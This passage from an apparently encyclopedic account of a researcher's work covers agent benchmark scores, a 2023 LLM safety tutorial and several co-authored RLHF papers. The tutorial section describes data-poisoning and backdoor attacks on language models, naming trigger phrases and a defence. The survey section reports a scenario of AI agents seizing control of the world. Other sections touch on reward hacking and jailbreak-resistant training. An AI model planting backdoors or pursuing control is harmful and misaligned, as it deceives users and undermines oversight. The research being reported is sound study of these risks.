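| Kimi-K2 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 12.3 | 22.6 | 20.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.2 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 20.5 |
| Nex-N1-32B | 14.7 | 9.4 | 18.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 12.3 | 9.9 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.3 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 6.4 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
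| Qwen3-32B | 6.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 4.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

All of these models date from 2025. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published AgentGym2 scores for newer models, so the table is a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

Messy conditions explain only part of the difficulty. When Xi and colleagues gave GPT-5 information that it would otherwise have had to find in files, its score on those tasks rose from 49.6% to 61.7%. Supplying the right tools raised its score on a second group of tasks from 46.8% to 53.6%, and removing false details raised it on a third from 40.7% to 48.1%. Even with these changes, most of its failures remained, and it still failed between 38% and 52% of the time, depending on the group. *AgentNoiseBench*, a separate benchmark for agents that use tools, addresses the same concern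 that idealised tests overstate how well agents will do in practice. *SciAgentGym* (2026), which Xi co-authored, tests agents on using scientific tools over several steps.

The most common faults were incorrect analysis and giving up too early. In one data task, the agent had to follow written rules for cleaning a table of doctors by country. It deleted every row without a figure for doctors, which left no countries in the table. The Nex-N1 models were also inconsistent. On a sample of 100 tasks, they solved more tasks when they had more attempts, but the share they solved on every attempt fell sharply.

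In AgentGym-RL, every model that Xi's group tested did better when it could take more turns. On the newer AgentGym2, however, the models that took the most turns were not the best, and the leaders typically used 20 to 30. The two findings are compatible, because a higher limit can help a given model even if a weaker model wastes more turns. But they suggest that a higher limit helps only agents that can use the extra turns productively.

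AgentGym2 doesn't directly test the earlier claim that AgentGym-RL's agents match commercial models, because Xi and colleagues included neither those agents nor o3. It does show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 51.8% across the five earlier environments and 20.7% on AgentGym2. The untrained Qwen3-8B, similar in size to the agent that had beaten Gemini, scored at most 5.5% on AgentGym2. Running that trained agent on AgentGym2 would show how much of its skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

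## Human-feedback training and statements on AI safety

The agents that Xi trained could learn from a program that checked whether they had finished a task, but no program can check in the same way whether an answer is helpful, honest or harmless. Xi has co-written a series of technical papers on training models from human preferences. Xi also wrote about the safety of language models in two texts from 2023, a conference tutorial and part of the agent survey.

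### The 2023 safety tutorial

Xi's most direct statement on safety is a 90-minute tutorial for the Chinese National Conference on Computational Linguistics, which took place in Harbin in August 2023. Xi, Zheng and Gui (2023), in *Safety and Ethical Concerns of Large Language Models*, cover three problems: social bias, poor robustness and poisoned training data. (Their speaker biographies call Xi a first-year master's student, which supports a start in 2022.)

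The tutorial defines bias as stereotyped associations and negative sentiment towards particular groups, and traces it mainly to the training data. It cites Hutchinson and colleagues, who found that phrases about people with disabilities attracted negative words unusually often, and that texts about mental illness mentioned gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often. Larger models still have such biases. Developers can correct the sources of bias, adjust a model's output probabilities or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the tutorial presents as a way to reduce some biases.

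The part on robustness draws on Xi's own research. Small changes to an input, a new prompt format or a different order of examples can still mislead large models. Adversarial training helps, but the computation it requires becomes a bigger problem as models grow. Searching for a robust subnetwork, as Xi did with early-bird tickets, may reduce accuracy. Better prompts, which need no extra training, may also help.

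In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. In the tutorial's main example, from 2017, altering two training examples made a model get more than 77% of the targeted test cases wrong, and altering ten made it get nearly all of them wrong. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. One group of researchers used the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" in film reviews as a trigger, and another used the meaningless word "cf". One defence is to delete a suspicious word and see whether the text becomes much more predictable. The written tutorial mentions this defence and one other, but the outline for the session on poisoning lists only attacks.

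All three problems concern what a model writes. Xi and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse by users, privacy, invented facts, job losses and the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. They take no position on regulation and don't rank the three problems. They conclude that bias remains important and that robustness and poisoning need more attention.

### Risks in the agent survey

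The agent survey, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, appeared a month later and covers most of the missing subjects. Xi is the first author, but the survey is a joint work, so a given statement in it isn't necessarily Xi's own view.

The survey's main point about security is that agents raise the stakes. An attack on a chatbot produces bad text, but the same attack on an agent could produce a destructive action. The attack might come through an image, a sound or altered instructions for a tool. The other concerns range from wrong answers to human extinction-style scenarios, and the wording is firmer for some than for others:

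| Concern | Proposed remedy | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that mislead an agent | Adversarial training, detection of altered inputs, human supervision | Tentative: these can help, but protecting every part of an agent is much harder |
| False, biased or overconfident answers | Visible reasoning, outside databases, process supervision, correction of bias | Tentative: these can help |
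| Propaganda, fraud, hacking or terrorism | Strict regulation before deployment, safer design, training to refuse | Firm: regulation is needed and companies "must" act |
| Unemployment | Education and a safety net | Indirect: the survey reports other researchers' calls for urgent action |
| Loss of human control | Understanding powerful agents before developing them, and ways to regulate their behaviour | Firm about the remedy, hedged about the risk |
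| Discrimination or bullying in simulated societies | Ethical guidelines and oversight | Firm: both are necessary |
| Leaks of personal data from an agent's memory | Privacy protections, regular deletion, user consent | Firm: protection is "essential" |
| Emotional dependence on agents | Guidance on healthy boundaries | Firm: guidance is "vital" |

In a single paragraph on loss of control, the survey warns that people, including developers, might struggle to understand, predict or control advanced agents. If agents became more intelligent than humans and developed ambitions, they could try to seize control of the world, with irreversible consequences. The survey compares them to Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. It says researchers should thoroughly understand how a powerful agent works before developing it. This is a very demanding requirement, and the survey doesn't explain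 how researchers could meet it or whether they should stop if they can't.

Elsewhere the survey presents agents that keep improving on their own as desirable, partly because they would need less human intervention. Its discussion of risk recommends human supervision but doesn't address the conflict between these two aims. The survey also doesn't take a position on whether language-model agents could lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks, as people can.

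"The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents: A Survey" proposes testing agents on their values as well as their usefulness, social skills and ability to keep learning. The tests of values would check whether an agent is honest about what it can't do, refuses dangerous requests and adapts to different cultures. Xi's later benchmarks, including AgentGym2, mainly measure usefulness.

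### How RLHF works

Xi is a co-author, and not the first author, of the papers on human feedback and alignment discussed below. They show what the Fudan group worked on, but they don't establish what Xi thinks about AI risk. Most of them try to improve some part of RLHF, which has three steps:

1. People write example conversations, and the model learns to imitate them through SFT.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers.
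3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and RL makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 2, the reward model r estimates the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

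Step 3 doesn't simply maximise the score. The full reward is

r_total = r(x, y) − η · KL(π_RL ‖ π_SFT)

where the KL term measures how far the model has moved from its SFT version, and η sets the size of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from answers like those of the SFT model, and its scores are less reliable for anything very different.

In 2023, step 3 usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which includes clipping, the safeguard that BAPO later modified. PPO needs four models at once: the model in training, its frozen SFT version, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn.

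### Secrets of RLHF

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) investigates why PPO often failed on language models. Xi is 13th of its 27 authors.

One cause was the reward model. In one example, a user wanted a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The reward model gave a higher score to an answer that confidently described kleicha as a porridge than to one that asked for more details. Training can make such mistakes worse, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores highly. With standard PPO, the scores kept rising, but ratings from human judges and GPT-4 didn't improve to match. Longer answers, more predictable wording and a growing distance from the SFT model were better warning signs than the reward.

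Zheng and colleagues combined the best-performing settings into PPO-max, which rescales and clips the rewards, trains the value model before the main run and applies the KL penalty to every token. The penalty was especially important. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and noticed little effect, but a weight of 0.05 kept training stable for much longer.

On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, annotators preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%. The difference was smaller for helpfulness, at 44% to 30%. In harmlessness comparisons with ChatGPT, judged by GPT-4, the English model lost 45% before RLHF and 24% after, while the Chinese model lost 37% before and 29% after. According to the paper's introduction, the results are comparable to ChatGPT's, but according to its evaluation, the models still lagged behind. PPO also lowered the Chinese model's score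 on a general knowledge test, although mixing in some of the original training text reduced the drop.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits this work with explaining why PPO needs such constraints, and describes PPO-max as more stable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes PPO as the dominant method in early large-scale RLHF and as a baseline that is still important but resource-intensive. Xi's later work on agents mainly uses GRPO, which doesn't need a value model.

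### Noisy preferences and better reward models

A reward model's quality is limited by the quality of the choices it learns from, and annotators often disagree on those choices. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of only 60–70%. Xi is fourth of the ten authors.

Their solution starts by training ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each pair of answers, they subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and average the result across the models. They call this average, μ, the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs in a widely used Anthropic dataset, which means that on average the models scored the rejected answer higher, even after training on the human labels.

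Some of these labels look wrong. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the annotator chose the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the human labels in the group with the lowest preference strength, compared with 96% in the highest. Training on the weakest 20% of the data was harmful, but reversing its labels made it about as useful as the rest.

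The most complete version of the method replaces each yes-or-no label with a probability:

L = −[α log p + (1 − α) log(1 − p)], with α = σ(μ)

Here p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice, and L is the error that training reduces. Ordinary training sets α to 1 for every pair. The study advice had a preference strength of −5.86, so α is about 0.003 and training in effect reverses the label. Two similar questions about a running routine had a strength near zero, so α is about 0.5 and the model learns to score them almost equally. A refusal to reveal a singer's home address had a strength of 9.16, which leaves the original label almost unchanged.

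This version won 69 of 100 comparisons against ordinary RLHF on harmful prompts and lost 7. On helpfulness, it won 24 and lost 16, with the rest tied. GPT-4 supplied the "true" preferences for checking the data, and a later version of GPT-4 judged the final answers, so the data check and the final evaluation aren't fully independent. However, Wang and colleagues found that human evaluators largely agreed with GPT-4.

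Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*, worked on the reward model's internal representations. These were often very similar for good and bad answers, which made the answers hard to tell apart. In one version of their method, the model processes each answer twice, with different sets of its parts randomly switched off, and learns to keep the two representations of the same answer close together and those of different answers apart. Xi is ninth of the 12 authors.

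The best version raised the reward model's average accuracy on four datasets from 64.8% to 65.9%. The effect on the final language model was sometimes much larger. One version won 66% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on harmful prompts and lost 7%, but the gains in helpfulness were again modest. Chen and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may conflict with training for helpfulness.

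### Adversarial prompts and stronger value models

Even an accurate reward model can't correct weaknesses that the training prompts never expose. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), on which Xi is eighth of 13 authors, adds a second language model to find them. This attacking model writes prompts that the defending model handles badly, and the defender learns to answer them better. A diversity requirement keeps the attacker from writing similar prompts repeatedly. This resembles the adversarial training in Xi's early work, except that the attacker writes whole prompts.

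Under mild assumptions, the process converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In experiments, it improved responses to harmful requests and to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The method requires training two models, and the experiments focused on safety. The defender still learns from a reward model, so an equilibrium doesn't guarantee good behaviour if the reward model's scores are wrong.

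*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026), on which Xi is third of 19 authors, assumes that some rewards will be wrong and tries to help the value model cope with them. It gives the value model extra training signals from a frozen language model, and a filter that helps it keep important words and ignore noise. The method consistently beat PPO and GRPO on dialogue, maths and science questions. The value model has a much larger role in this method than in the group's 2023 work, where different ways of initialising it led to similar results. Another paper that Xi co-wrote, *Inverse-Q\** (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2024), instead removed the need for separate reward and value models.

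### RealBehavior and the aims of alignment

*RealBehavior* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), on which Xi is third author, is more about what to align a model with than how to align it. Researchers had begun giving language models psychological tests designed for people. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the results were reproducible, were consistent with each other and with outside evidence, and applied beyond the original test. They found that simply reusing human tests can't faithfully describe all of a model's human-like behaviour.

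They also argue that developers should align models with a wider variety of objectives, because a narrow set could restrict the models' range of characteristics. This complicates the later work on noisy preferences. When ten reward models disagree with an annotator, the annotator may have made a mistake, as with the study advice, or may want something most other people don't. Reversing the label would then erase a genuine preference instead of correcting a mistake.
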